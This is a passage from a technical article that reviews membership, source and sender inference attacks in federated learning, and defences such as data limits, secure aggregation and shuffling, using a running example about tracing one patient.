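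| Data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial people | 88.8% | 91.1% | 87.6% |
| Roles in Shakespeare's plays | 63.8% | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| FEMNIST handwriting | 50.4% | 37.5% | 30.4% |

The high score came entirely from the artificial people, whom Li and colleagues had designed to be at least a set distance apart. On real handwriting, the attack was no better than guessing. The clients' models had also learned nothing general from the artificial people. In a later test on ten of these targets, the local models gave the right answer for 75% of the target's training points but only 50% of new ones, which is chance when there are two possible answers.

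The other conditions also favored the attacker. The target supplied half of the data at each of the five clients, and the server had three quarters of the target's samples. Li and colleagues then reduced the target's share of each client's data to 10%, using ten targets on whom the attack had worked relatively well. Accuracy fell from 68% to 54% for the Shakespeare roles and from 67% to 48% for the handwriting. It stayed above 90% for the artificial people, though privacy noise in the clients' training lowered accuracy in a similar test to near guessing. One patient among thousands would make up far less than 10% of a hospital's data, so these results give little reason to think that the attack would find Maria.

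If the server knows how many clients to name, it can instead compare the clients' average losses on the target's fresh samples, as in source inference. This simpler method was no better than guessing in the main test, where clients made five passes over their data. With 15 passes, it reached 78% on ten Shakespeare roles, while the two versions of the embedding attack reached 60% and 67%. After a single short round, the local models predicted only 1% to 4% of Shakespeare's words correctly, so they had probably learned too little for the loss to reveal much.

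### Recognising a client by its update

A server that receives updates without names, for instance because an intermediary shuffles them, can still try to recognise the senders. Clients with different data change the model in different directions, and a client whose users' habits or patients stay the same tends to change it in a similar way each time.

Orekondy, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Controlling User Linkability in Decentralized Learning*, used updates to link a person's devices. A server that has already seen updates from someone's phone tries to recognise an update from the same person's tablet, which contains different photographs. With image classifiers, it succeeded 85% of the time on one dataset and 52% on another. These rates are 48 and 175 times those of guessing, which implies roughly 55 and 340 candidates. The experiment is closer to tracing with fresh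 samples than most work on updates, because the link has to come from something the person's photographs have in common.

A more recent experiment achieved higher accuracy, but on an easier task. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (Akarma, Syed and colleagues, 2026) studies connected vehicles that train a model on data from their motion sensors. The server records ten clients' updates for eight rounds, along with the senders' names, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then has to name the senders in rounds 9 to 20. Three kinds of classifier did this almost perfectly, whereas guessing would be right 10% of the time.

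As a stand-in for vehicle data, Akarma and colleagues used a standard set of recordings from 30 people walking, sitting and doing four other activities. They divided the recordings among the clients mainly by activity, not by person, so one client might have had mostly walking and another mostly sitting. Each client had the same recordings in every round, so the classifiers could succeed by recognising ten fixed mixes of activities. A server trying to recognise a driver from one month's journeys to the next would face a harder problem, closer to the one that Orekondy and colleagues studied.

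It is also hard to explain why the attack's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 12.7% when the clients limited the length of their updates. Akarma and colleagues infer that the attack had relied mainly on length, but their classifiers rescaled every update to the same length before using it, so length should hardly have mattered. Shorter updates also change how the shared model develops, which may explain some of the drop.

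Identifying who sent an update is different from proving that a client took part. In the vehicle experiment, the server has to decide which of ten known clients sent an update. A classifier trained on those ten would attribute an update from an eleventh client to one of them. In tracing, the attacker has to decide whether a particular client contributed at all, perhaps with only the finished model to go on. Even a perfect score at recognising senders doesn't measure how well an attacker could do this. Orekondy and colleagues came closer to tracing by also testing an open-world version, where the sender may be a client the server has never seen.

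In an ordinary federation, the server can already identify who sent each update, so an attack that recognises senders gains it little. Such an attack matters when the system is supposed to keep senders anonymous, though even then it threatens phone owners much more than patients. Linking two anonymous updates to the same phone can help build up a history of its owner, but recognising a hospital's update doesn't reveal whether a particular patient is in its data.

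### Reconstructing a client's typical data

All the attacks on people so far start with a suspect, because the attacker needs samples from the target. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) tried to produce such samples from a client's updates. If a phone contains mostly photographs of its owner, a server that can generate a typical photograph may be able to identify the owner without starting from a suspect.

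The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for the discriminator to misclassify them.

Normally, the discriminator needs real images to learn from, and the server has none from the client. But it has the client's update, which is the change that training on those images made to the model. Wang and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the same structure as the shared model, apart from the output layer, so that the server can add the client's update to it directly. The discriminator learns to answer three questions about an image:

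- Is it real or generated? For this, the server uses a separate collection of real images.
- Which class does it belong to?
- Does it come from the target client or from another one? The server first estimates representative images for every client from the clients' updates, and uses them as examples.

Earlier GAN attacks came from a participant, who sees only the combined updates, and they produced typical images of a class, such as an average "3" across all clients. Wang and colleagues instead target a particular client, and they report reconstructing that client's images in experiments on MNIST digits and a set of face photographs.

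In the passive version, the server runs the federation normally and uses the updates as they arrive. In the active version, the server keeps a separate copy of the model that only the target client trains, so other clients' updates don't dilute what the copy learns about the target.

A generated image resembles the client's data but doesn't prove that the data include any particular image. How much it reveals about a person depends on how many people the data describe. A typical face from one person's phone may be recognisable. If the client is a hospital with thousands of patients, a typical brain scan identifies nobody, although it might show what kind of patients the hospital treats.

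*Who Owns This Sample* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reconstruction for source inference. It studies graph neural networks, which learn from records and the links between them, such as people in a social network or papers that cite one another. Each client has one part of the graph, and the attacker wants to know which client a given record belongs to. The attacker is another participant who intercepts the gradients that the others upload, and so sees what the server would see.

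The attacker starts with an invented graph and adjusts it until its gradient nearly matches the intercepted one. To keep the result plausible, the attacker also favors graphs with few links and with similar records linked together. The attacker then runs the reconstructed records through the shared model and averages their embeddings for each class. This gives each client a typical record for each class, such as a typical biology paper. The attacker attributes the target record to the client whose typical record of the same class is nearest to it.

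This comparison within a class avoids the simplest form of the class-mix problem in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. But it still measures resemblance, so even a biology paper that no client had would have a nearest client. The attacker must also know the labels and the link density, and must read the uploads. Ordinary encryption prevents a participant from reading other clients' uploads, but the server receives them directly, so the method is more realistic as a server's attack than as a participant's.

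### Servers that change the model

An active server can alter the model it sends to one or all clients so that the target's data affect the update more strongly.

*Where Does This Data Come From?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) strengthens source inference in two ways. First, after averaging the updates, the server raises the shared model's loss on the target record, as the active participant did in the attack by Nasr and colleagues, and then checks which client's local training lowers it again. Second, the server also raises the loss on altered copies of the record, such as rotated, cropped or noisy versions of an image, and later names the client with the lowest average loss over the record and its copies. A client that merely has similar data may get a low loss on the original by chance, but is less likely to get one on every copy.

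They tested the two changes separately and together, with ten clients, very uneven data and ten local passes. The table shows how often the server identified the right client.

| Data | Ordinary source inference | Raised loss only | Altered copies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 66.2% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 62.5% | 67.3% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Artificial data | 51.7% | 55.6% | 61.4% | 65.7% |
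| MNIST digits | 42.3% | 44.7% | 60.1% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the altered copies. An honest-but-curious server could use those too, because testing a client's model on a rotated image doesn't interfere with training. Raising the loss adds another two to six percentage points. A client's data remained hard to identify when the data were evenly split, where both changes together raised the score from 28.2% to 31.6% on the shopping records and from 51.1% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10.

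Interference also lowered the shared model's accuracy on the artificial data, from 91.65% to 88.51%. With gentler settings, accuracy fell only to 90.87%, but the server then identified the right client 61.4% of the time, the same rate it had achieved using altered copies without raising the loss.

Chen, Xu and colleagues did not test whether clients would notice the attack. A drop of one to three points in accuracy could easily pass for normal variation. The client with the target record has a better chance of noticing, because the loss on that record keeps rising between rounds even though the client has just trained on it. But the client would have to track the loss on individual records, which a hospital could do more easily than a phone owner.

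A server can detect members much more accurately if it designs part of the model for that purpose. Li, Arazzi and colleagues describe an attack by Pichler and colleagues that inserts a specially built network into the client's model and detects members with perfect accuracy. This is possible because many units in common neural networks output zero unless the input passes a threshold, and a record for which a unit outputs zero doesn't change that unit's parameters in training. In principle, a server can therefore build a unit that responds to the target record and to practically nothing else. If the unit's parameters have changed when the client returns the model, the client has the record.

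The server no longer has to judge whether a loss is suspiciously low, so easy records and similar clients cause no false alarms, and the model doesn't have to overfit. But the attack tests for only one exact record. A unit built for Maria's old scan would normally not respond to a new one, and a unit that responded to anything similar would also respond to other patients' scans. Even perfect membership inference therefore doesn't let the server trace a person without error.

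The chance of detection depends on whether anyone inspects the model. A hospital's engineers could look for units that don't respond to any of their data, or compare their model with the one another hospital received. Comparing models would expose a server that sends an altered model to one client, but not a server that sends the same altered model to all of them. A phone owner would have to rely on the app's developer for such checks, and in many phone federations the developer also runs the server.

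## Which people are easiest to trace and what limiting their data does

People are easier to trace if their writing is distinctive, for example because they end every email with an unusual nickname, or if they supplied a large share of the training data, such as a tenth. Kandpal and colleagues derived two bounds that relate both factors to their attack's score, which compares a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of a reference model. They and others tested simple ways for developers to reduce the risk, such as limiting each person's data or deleting duplicates.

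### Bounds on the attack score

Let α be the target's share of the training data. P is the distribution of texts that the target tends to write, and Q is the distribution for everyone else in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues assume that the attacked model has perfectly learned the mixture of P and Q, and that the reference model has perfectly learned Q. If the attacker has many of the target's texts, the average score approaches an expected value T, and

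log α + KL(P‖Q) < T ≤ α · χ²(P‖Q)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) both measure how far P, the distribution of texts the target writes, is from Q, the distribution for other people. Both use the ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more likely the target is than other people to write the text x. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the texts that the target writes. χ² is the average of the ratio over the same texts, minus 1. Both are zero for someone who writes exactly like the others. A few texts that hardly anyone else would write raise χ² far more than KL, because logarithms shrink large ratios.

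In an invented example, half of Bo's emails contain a nickname that appears in only 0.1% of other people's. If nothing else about the emails matters, the ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500 for emails with the nickname and 0.5/0.999 ≈ 0.5 for the rest. This gives

KL = 0.5 · log 500 + 0.5 · log 0.5 = 2.76

χ² = 0.5 · 500 + 0.5 · 0.5 − 1 = 249.25

Half of Cal's emails start with "Hello", compared with 40% of other people's, so Cal's KL is 0.02 and χ² is 0.04. The next table also gives the exact expected score, which is easy to calculate in a case this simple.

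| Person | Share of the data | Lower bound | Expected score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo | 10% | 0.46 | 1.94 | 24.9 |
| Bo | 1% | −1.84 | 0.89 | 2.49 |
| Bo | 0.01% | −6.45 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Cal | 10% | −2.28 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Bo is more exposed with 0.01% of the data than Cal is with 10%. Under these assumptions the expected score can never be negative, so the lower bound is informative only for Bo at 10%. The upper bound is more useful because it is close to the exact value for small shares. It is also proportional to the share α, so a small enough share protects even very distinctive people.

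Real models don't meet the bounds' assumptions. In the experiments, for example, the reference was a general language model that had not been trained specifically on the other people's texts. The bounds predict which people are more exposed, but not by how much, because they don't give an AUC. The AUC depends on both the target's expected score and how much scores vary among people.

### Distinctive data

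Enron senders were much easier to trace than Reddit users (AUC 0.88 versus 0.56). Their emails were more distinctive, but each sender also had a larger share of the data, so this comparison doesn't separate the two factors.

The handwriting and Shakespeare experiments of Suri and colleagues make a better comparison, because both spread each person's data evenly over 16 clients. With fresh samples, the attack correctly classified 82% of the writers but only 50% of the Shakespeare roles, which is no better than guessing. The model's losses were almost identical for roles inside and outside the training data. Suri and colleagues think this may be because the model predicts the next letter, and all the roles use English letters in much the same way.

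Li and colleagues found the opposite order, with 64% accuracy on the Shakespeare roles and 50% on the handwriting. Their Shakespeare model predicted the next word, and characters differ more in their words than in their letters. Their attack also differed, examining each client's model after a single round, so the task may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the same people can be easy or hard to trace depending on what the model is trained to do.

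Li and colleagues also compared two targets in each dataset, one on whom the attack had worked well and one on whom it had worked badly. In the handwriting data, the easily traced writer's images were 8% to 13% further from other writers' images than the hard-to-trace writer's were, measured pixel by pixel. The artificial people and the Shakespeare roles showed smaller differences in the same direction. This is weak evidence because there were only two targets per dataset, but it fits the bounds.

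Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs) are an extreme case, distinctive enough to identify people. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* attacked models that predict the next stretch of an EEG or of a household's electricity use. Each model trained on data from 20 people or households, and the attacker had to tell them from 20 others. The table shows the average share of members that the best attack identified at a threshold that allowed no false positives.

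| Model and attacker | EEG | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| N-HiTS model, shadow models may include the targets' data | 100% | 73% |
| LSTM model, shadow models may include the targets' data | 41% | 38% |
| N-HiTS model, shadow models exclude the targets' data | 42% | 13% |

N-HiTS is the newer and more accurate type of model. The attacker in all three rows had all of the target's records, including those used in training, so these results don't show how well the attack would work with fresh samples. Twenty non-members are also too few to distinguish a false positive rate of zero from one of a few per cent. EEGs may have been easier to trace partly because they had three channels and a reading every four milliseconds, while the electricity data had one reading an hour.

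An attacker with fresh samples relies on traits that persist over time. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* tested this in 2026 by fine-tuning models only on documents from before a cutoff date and attacking them with later ones. With the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, the attack identified 20% of news websites, compared with 24% when the documents were not separated by date. For Enron senders, the figure fell from 33% to 23%, and for Reddit users it stayed between 17% and 18%. The cutoff also removed many training documents, which may explain some of the decline.

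Research on single records has found a related pattern. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, among records that are vulnerable to membership inference at all, those that are harder for the model to learn leak more. However, *PQFed* (2025), which used the CIFAR-10 photographs and the MNIST digits, reports that the risk differed little between federated clients, especially with strong privacy noise. The photographs have no natural owners, so this result is weak evidence about clients whose data come from distinctive people.

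Developers can remove some distinctive details before training, such as names and signatures in emails. This is harder with medical data. A rare disease makes a patient stand out, and a model meant to recognise that disease has to learn from such patients.

### Repeated phrases and duplicate documents

To study the people most at risk, Kandpal and colleagues added canaries, which are artificial users designed to measure how much a model leaks. They made each canary from a real user in three steps:

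1. Pick one of the user's documents at random.
2. Copy a random passage from it, between 1 and 100 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Insert the passage at a random place in every one of the user's documents.

A canary whose documents share a passage resembles a person with a fixed email signature or a favourite phrase. With 100 training documents per canary, a shared passage of 10 tokens raised the AUC on Reddit from 0.56 to 0.65, and one of 5 tokens raised it on CC News from 0.63 to 0.69. Longer passages made the canaries even easier to trace.

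Some real users' data repeats whole documents. In the CC News data, 11% of the articles were exact copies of another article from the same website, mostly because of mistakes by the program that collected them. One British consumer site had about 3,000 copies of the same notice about choosing a care home. Removing the copies lowered the attack's AUC from 0.657 to 0.591, and the share of websites identified at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 4.3% to 1.8%.

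Removing exact copies has almost no downside, and a model rarely needs 3,000 copies of a notice. But it can't stop the attack on its own, because the attack also worked on the Enron and Reddit data, which contained no such copies. It also wouldn't remove the canaries' passages, because the documents containing them differ. To find those, a developer would have to search for repeated text within documents, and might delete something the model needs.

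In a federation, each client can remove duplicates from its own data without sharing anything. But if two hospitals hold the same record of Maria's, neither can tell that it is a duplicate.

### Limits on each person's data

The bounds suggest that people with a smaller share of the data are safer. Kandpal and colleagues compared two samples of Reddit comments and found an AUC of 0.60 with 2,774 users and 0.56 with 5,194, where each user had a smaller share. This is only a rough comparison because the two samples had different users in their training data. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, attacks on the electricity model also became less effective as the training data grew from 10 to 40 households.

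Developers who can't find more people can still use less data from each. When Kandpal and colleagues reduced the number of documents per canary on CC News from 100 to 5, the AUC fell from 0.77 to almost 0.5. The canaries shared a 10-token passage, so the limit worked even for people who were unusually easy to trace. Results on Reddit were similar.

Part of that drop probably came from the canaries' shrinking share of the data. A limit that applies to everyone is less useful for reducing shares. If 1,000 people each contribute 5 documents instead of 100, each person's share is still 0.1%. Training on less data from each person may help, but the bounds stay the same.

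A limit on everyone's data mainly protects the heaviest contributors. One website supplied 24,480 of the 660,000 CC News articles, or 3.7%, while the median site supplied 87. A limit of 100 articles per site would cut the largest site's share to about 0.05%. It would also discard more than half of all articles, so the median site's share would more than double even though it would still have 87 articles.

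How much training data a limit leaves therefore depends on how many people contribute. The Gboard model described earlier learned from about 8.5 million devices. Five examples from each would still total over 40 million, and no device would have a noticeable share. The Enron model trained on about 41,000 emails from 68 senders. Five from each would leave 340 emails, less than 1% of the original data, and each sender would still account for 1.5% of them.

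*Source-balanced Capped Fisher* provides newer evidence that limiting each person's data isn't enough in small groups. Two of its models trained on only 16 comments per person, one using 84 Reddit users and the other 50 developers of the Chromium web browser. With a simple average of the scores, the AUC was 0.64 for the Reddit users and 0.62 for the developers. Both exceed the 0.56 for the thousands of Reddit users in the 2024 experiment, who had at least 100 comments each. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer attack also divides each document's score by its length, which made it more accurate. A signal this weak is still poor evidence against an individual. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the attack identified 9.5% of the Reddit users in the training data and 6% of the developers.

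A data limit that defeats one attack may fail against a better one. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) raised the share of training records detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 1.8% to 14%, just by scoring the records differently. Their attack tests single records, but averaging better record scores could also improve tracing.

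If each hospital in a federation uses at most five records per patient, someone treated at three of them can still contribute fifteen. To limit each patient's total, the hospitals would have to find out which patients they share, and that could reveal where someone was treated unless they matched the records cryptographically.

A person's influence also depends on how the server averages the clients' models. Federated averaging gives larger clients more weight, so each record counts about equally. If the server instead gave the three clinics in the first section equal weight, a patient at clinic A (10 records) would have six times as much influence as a patient at clinic C (60 records).

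### Overfitting to people

Developers often check for overfitting by testing a model on new records from the people whose data it trained on. This check misses the kind of overfitting that makes tracing possible. As described earlier, Kandpal and colleagues' models kept improving on new texts by people in the training data while getting worse on everyone else's. To detect this, a developer has to keep some people out of the training data and compare the model's loss on their records with its loss on new records from people it trained on.

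The gap between the losses and the attack's AUC grew together during training, with a rank correlation of at least 0.994 on every dataset. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training have a high rank correlation. But a connection makes sense, since the attack works by detecting this difference between the two groups.

Kandpal and colleagues conclude that stopping training early, the standard remedy for overfitting, would make the model noticeably worse if done soon enough to prevent tracing. The attack reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of training on CC News and 18% on Reddit, while the models were still improving.

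The 95% figure understates how useful early stopping would be, however, because guessing alone gives an AUC of 0.5. On CC News, 95% of the final AUC is about 0.63, which is four fifths of the way from guessing to the final result. On Reddit it is 0.53, only about half of the way, so stopping at that point would have removed about half of the attacker's advantage, though that advantage was small to begin with.

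The choice of test data affects when a developer stops training. Kandpal and colleagues kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on new texts by people in the training data, and *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* used the same rule. This rule tends to prolong training, because that loss can keep falling while the model overfits to those people. On CC News, *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* kept the model from the ninth of ten passes over the data. Testing on texts by people outside the training data would usually end training sooner.

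Early stopping doesn't reliably prevent tracing. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, training stopped when the forecasting models' error on people outside the training data no longer improved, but the attack on the EEG model could still identify everyone.

### Smaller models and clipped gradients

Model size made little difference on CC News, where the AUC was about 0.65 for models with both 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, even though smaller models have less capacity to memorise. The type of model mattered much more in the forecasting experiments. N-HiTS exposed all 20 people in its training data, while the older LSTM exposed about 8 but predicted EEGs less accurately.

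Gradient clipping limits how much one training step can change a model. If a gradient is longer than a set maximum, the developer shortens it and keeps its direction. Kandpal and colleagues tried clipping each document's gradient, and also each batch's combined gradient, with a maximum so low that they clipped nearly every gradient. Neither method made the CC News canaries harder to trace.

The canaries' gradients were about as long as those of real users, so clipping affected both groups alike. Clipping would help more if a few unusually long gradients caused the leak. If the leak comes from a hundred documents whose gradients all point in a similar direction, shortening each one doesn't remove the pattern. The models were also trained with Adam, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients and so cancels much of the effect of shortening them all. Clipping has little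 downside, but it is useful against tracing mainly as preparation for adding the noise that differential privacy requires.

### Patterns in 720 artificial federations

Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a single factor. Suri and colleagues therefore generated artificial federations in 720 configurations. They represented each person by a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, kept the means a minimum distance apart, and distributed people at random among 10 or 100 clients. The same person could be at several clients.

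The attacker already knew whether many of the people were members and used that knowledge to set the threshold, so the results show roughly the best this attack could do. In half of the configurations, it did no better than guessing. In the others, its F1 score reached up to about 0.95. The table shows the main trends.

| Factor | Effect on tracing |
|---|---|
| Repeated records, like regular purchases | Much easier than when every record is unique |
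| Features per record, up to 1,000 | Easier with more features, then levels off |
| Size of the network | Close to guessing if the network is too small for the task; easier with larger networks, then levels off |
| Rounds of training | Easier with more rounds, then levels off shortly after the loss does |
| People in the federation, with 10 per client | Harder with more people |
| Records per person, with 100 or 500 people per client | Easier with more records, then levels off |

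With only 10 people per client, the number of records per person had no consistent effect. Configurations where precision and F1 both exceeded 0.9 typically had 1,000 features, repeated records, at least three hidden layers and at least 20 rounds of training.

These trends mostly match the results on real data. The risk levels off as networks grow, which could explain why a language model ten times larger was no easier to attack, if the smaller one already had enough capacity. The effect of training time fits less well, because the risk in the handwriting experiment was already high after two rounds.

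The effect of the number of features may be partly an artefact of the artificial task, which was to say whether an odd or even number of a record's features were positive. Neural networks have great difficulty learning that rule when there are many features, so a network that fits its training data has probably memorised the data.

A test with biological data supports the same conclusion, however. *FPLIER* (2026) describes a federated model of gene activity, the extent to which each gene is switched on in a sample. Membership inference became much less effective when the researchers added public samples or reduced the number of dimensions. Hospitals that can't recruit more patients can use both measures. Public samples help only if they are similar enough to the hospitals' own, and reducing the number of dimensions may discard differences between patients that the model needs.

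## Defences that hide or alter clients' updates

A curious server's strongest attacks depend on reading each client's update separately. Clients can prevent this by masking their updates so that the server learns only the total, or by mixing them so that the server can't tell which client sent which update. They can also change what they send, for example by withholding part of the model.

### Adding up updates without reading them

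In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 3, 5 and −2. Clients 1 and 2 share a mask of 1, clients 1 and 3 share a mask of 2, and clients 2 and 3 share a mask of 4.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
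|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 +2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 +4 | 8 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 −4 | −8 |
| **Total** | **6** | **0** | **6** |

The server gets the correct total without learning any of the three updates. For a real update, the two clients use one short shared secret to generate a separate mask for every parameter. In federated averaging, each client multiplies its update by its weight before masking it.

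Masks this small would still reveal something about the updates, because a client that sends −8 probably has a lower update than one that sends 8. Real protocols therefore let numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. With a limit of 100, client 3 sends 92 instead of −8, and the total of 106 wraps around to 6. If the clients choose their masks uniformly at random from 0 to 99, every masked value is equally likely whatever the update was.

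Masking clients' updates stops the server from attacking any one of them directly. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership inference attack on clients' models using CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack's precision was 70.4% without masks and 49.8% with them, which is no better than guessing. Masking also prevents source inference, which compares the loss of each client's model on a record, because the server can't compute those losses from masked models.

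But masking does not change the shared model, so an outsider or participant who runs Maria's data through it learns exactly as much as they would without masks. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this point about a joint analysis of donors' immune cells, where masking protects the messages between institutions but does not limit what the published result reveals about a donor.

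### What the totals reveal

The server also sees the total for each round, and other clients' updates may hide one client's update poorly. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, study a server that has two candidates for a client's update and has to decide from a single round's total which one the client sent. They treat the sum of the other clients' updates as noise. If this noise is roughly normal with covariance matrix Σ, the server's chances depend on

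Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′))

where x and x′ are the two candidates. Δ is the distance between them, measured in standard deviations of the noise. At a given false positive rate (FPR), the best test has a true positive rate of

TPR = Φ(Δ + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

In one of their theoretical examples, each parameter of an update is an independent random number between −½ and ½, and there are 20 other clients. The two candidates are as far apart as possible, with every parameter −½ in one and ½ in the other. For d parameters, Δ is then √(12d/20). The table applies the formula at a false positive rate of 1%.

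| Parameters | Δ | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 87% |
| 40 | 4.9 | 99.5% |

Each parameter gives only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up across parameters, as it did across SNPs in the 2008 genomic test. Real models have thousands or millions of parameters, though these are correlated and so carry less information than independent ones. Ngo and colleagues therefore also tested federated averaging on census records and handwritten digits. They found that the server could keep both kinds of error low at once, and concluded that clients need further protection, such as added noise.

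The attack assumes that the server has two complete candidate updates, chosen to be easy to tell apart, and can estimate the average and spread of everyone else's. To trace Maria this way, the server would need her hospital's update with and without her records, which it could compute only if it had the rest of the hospital's data. Those two updates would also be far more alike than the candidates in the test. The result refutes the claim that adding up updates is enough to protect any client, but it doesn't show that a server can trace a patient.

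A server with less prior knowledge can combine the totals from many rounds to work out individual updates. Suppose the three clients above sent the same updates every time, and only two of them took part in each round. Clients 1 and 2 together give 8, clients 1 and 3 give 1, and clients 2 and 3 give 3. The server can calculate each client's update from these totals. For example, client 1's update is (8 + 1 − 3)/2 = 3.

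Real updates change from round to round, so the server can only estimate each client's average. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) makes the estimate more reliable by reducing each update to a single score, which is higher if the client appears to have trained on a target record. The score is linear (the score of a total equals the total of the scores), so the server can compute it from the masked updates and then work out which clients contributed the high scores.

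In Kerkouche and colleagues' experiments, ten of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 had the target image. The method's F1 peaked at 0.86 in one membership test and 0.79 in another, whereas naming every client would give 0.18. They distributed the images at random, so the server couldn't do well just by knowing which client had many pictures of deer, but it had 5,000 or 6,000 similar images of its own. The attack was less accurate with more clients or more images per client, and it needed about 100 rounds to work well.

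The attack also depends on a changing group of participants. If the same hospitals take part in every round, the server gets the same equation each time and can't solve it. In the Gboard run described earlier, the average device took part only about twice, which gives the server too few equations per device. The attack is best suited to a medium-sized federation whose members each join many, but not all, rounds. Clients could make it harder by leaving out some of their records in some rounds, though this would slow training. Even when the attack succeeds, it finds only the clients that have one exact record, so it can miss clients that have other data about the same person.

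### Servers that send different models

Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) points out that the server can influence those updates, because clients compute them from the model it sends. A malicious server can send the target client one model and all the others a different model that makes them return updates of zero, so the sum is the target's own update. The attack takes one round, works with any number of clients, and succeeds even if the cryptography is perfect.

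The other clients could easily notice that their updates contain only zeros, so Pasquini and colleagues also tested a subtler version that affects just two parameters and reveals only whether a particular image was in the target's training batch. It never missed an image that was in the batch. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst case. The false alarms came from images that resembled the one being sought. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a server could use this version to look for a whole category, such as red cars, but they did not test whether it could recognise a person.

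They discuss three repairs:

- **Withholding empty updates.** A client that computes an update of zero leaves the protocol, and the server then can't unmask the total. This stops only the cruder attack.
- **Comparing models.** Each client sends the others a digitally signed fingerprint of the model it received, and stops if any two differ. This can add an exchange of messages to each round.
- **Tying the masks to the model.** Each pair of clients computes its mask from the shared secret and the model together. If client 3 in the example received a different model, its masks might be 7 and 1 instead of 2 and 4. It would send −10, and the server would get a meaningless total of 4. This needs no extra messages.

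The last two repairs work only if clients have a trustworthy way to get one another's public keys, since otherwise the server could impersonate them. They also don't stop a server from sending the same altered model to everybody, although the server then can't tell whose data caused a reaction. In asynchronous federations, clients normally train on different versions of the model, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the server altered the model. Pasquini and colleagues describe an efficient repair for those systems as an open problem.

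Noise doesn't help if the server is supposed to add it after computing the total, because a malicious server can skip that step.

### Shuffling the updates

A shuffler is an intermediary that receives the clients' updates and passes them to the server in random order. *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, ICLR 2026) shows why shuffling is a weak defence against source inference and proposes a stronger form of it.

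The shuffler can be a single organisation or a chain of servers that each mix the messages again. What clients have to trust depends on the design:

| Shuffler | Clients must trust | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | That it shuffles honestly and keeps the updates it sees secret | None |
| Chain of servers that follow the protocol | That at least one keeps its mixing order secret from the server | Layers of encryption |
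| Chain of servers that may cheat | That at least one is honest | Layers of encryption, and proofs that nobody altered a message |

If each hospital runs one server in the chain, it needs to trust only itself. Without the proofs, a dishonest shuffler could tamper with updates unnoticed, as *RAIN* (2026) notes. The proofs take a lot of computation, so Athanasiou and colleagues suggest attaching them to a sample of the parameters.

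Shuffling whole updates removes the clients' names from them but leaves each client's model intact. A server that has a few records typical of one hospital can run them through every anonymous model, and the model that predicts them best probably belongs to that hospital. The server can then use source inference as before. The records don't have to come from the hospital's training data. In the main experiments, the server had 5% as many records as the target client had trained on, and tests with 0.5% and 1% led to similar conclusions.

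Athanasiou and colleagues also tried shuffling each layer of the network separately, then each parameter, and designed an attack against each version. With ten clients and very uneven data, source inference on CIFAR-100 was right about 78% of the time after the server had undone the shuffling of whole models, and about 60% after it had partly undone the shuffling of layers. Shuffling individual parameters worked better. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the server's success from 50% to 28%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

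Their own method breaks every parameter into bits and shuffles those. Each client rounds its parameters to whole numbers, divides each number by several small divisors and sends only the remainders. With the updates 3, 5 and −2 and the divisors 3, 5 and 7, the remainders are as follows. (For −2, the client adds the divisor until the result is no longer negative.)

| Update | Divided by 3 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 |
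|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **3** | **6** | **13** |
| **Remainder of the total** | **0** | **1** | **6** |

The clients write each remainder as a row of ones followed by zeros. For the divisor 5, they send 11100, 00000 and 11100. The shuffler mixes the 15 bits, and the server counts six ones, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The only number between −52 and 52 with remainders 0, 1 and 6 is 6, the correct total. Without the division step, a five-digit parameter would need about 100,000 bits.

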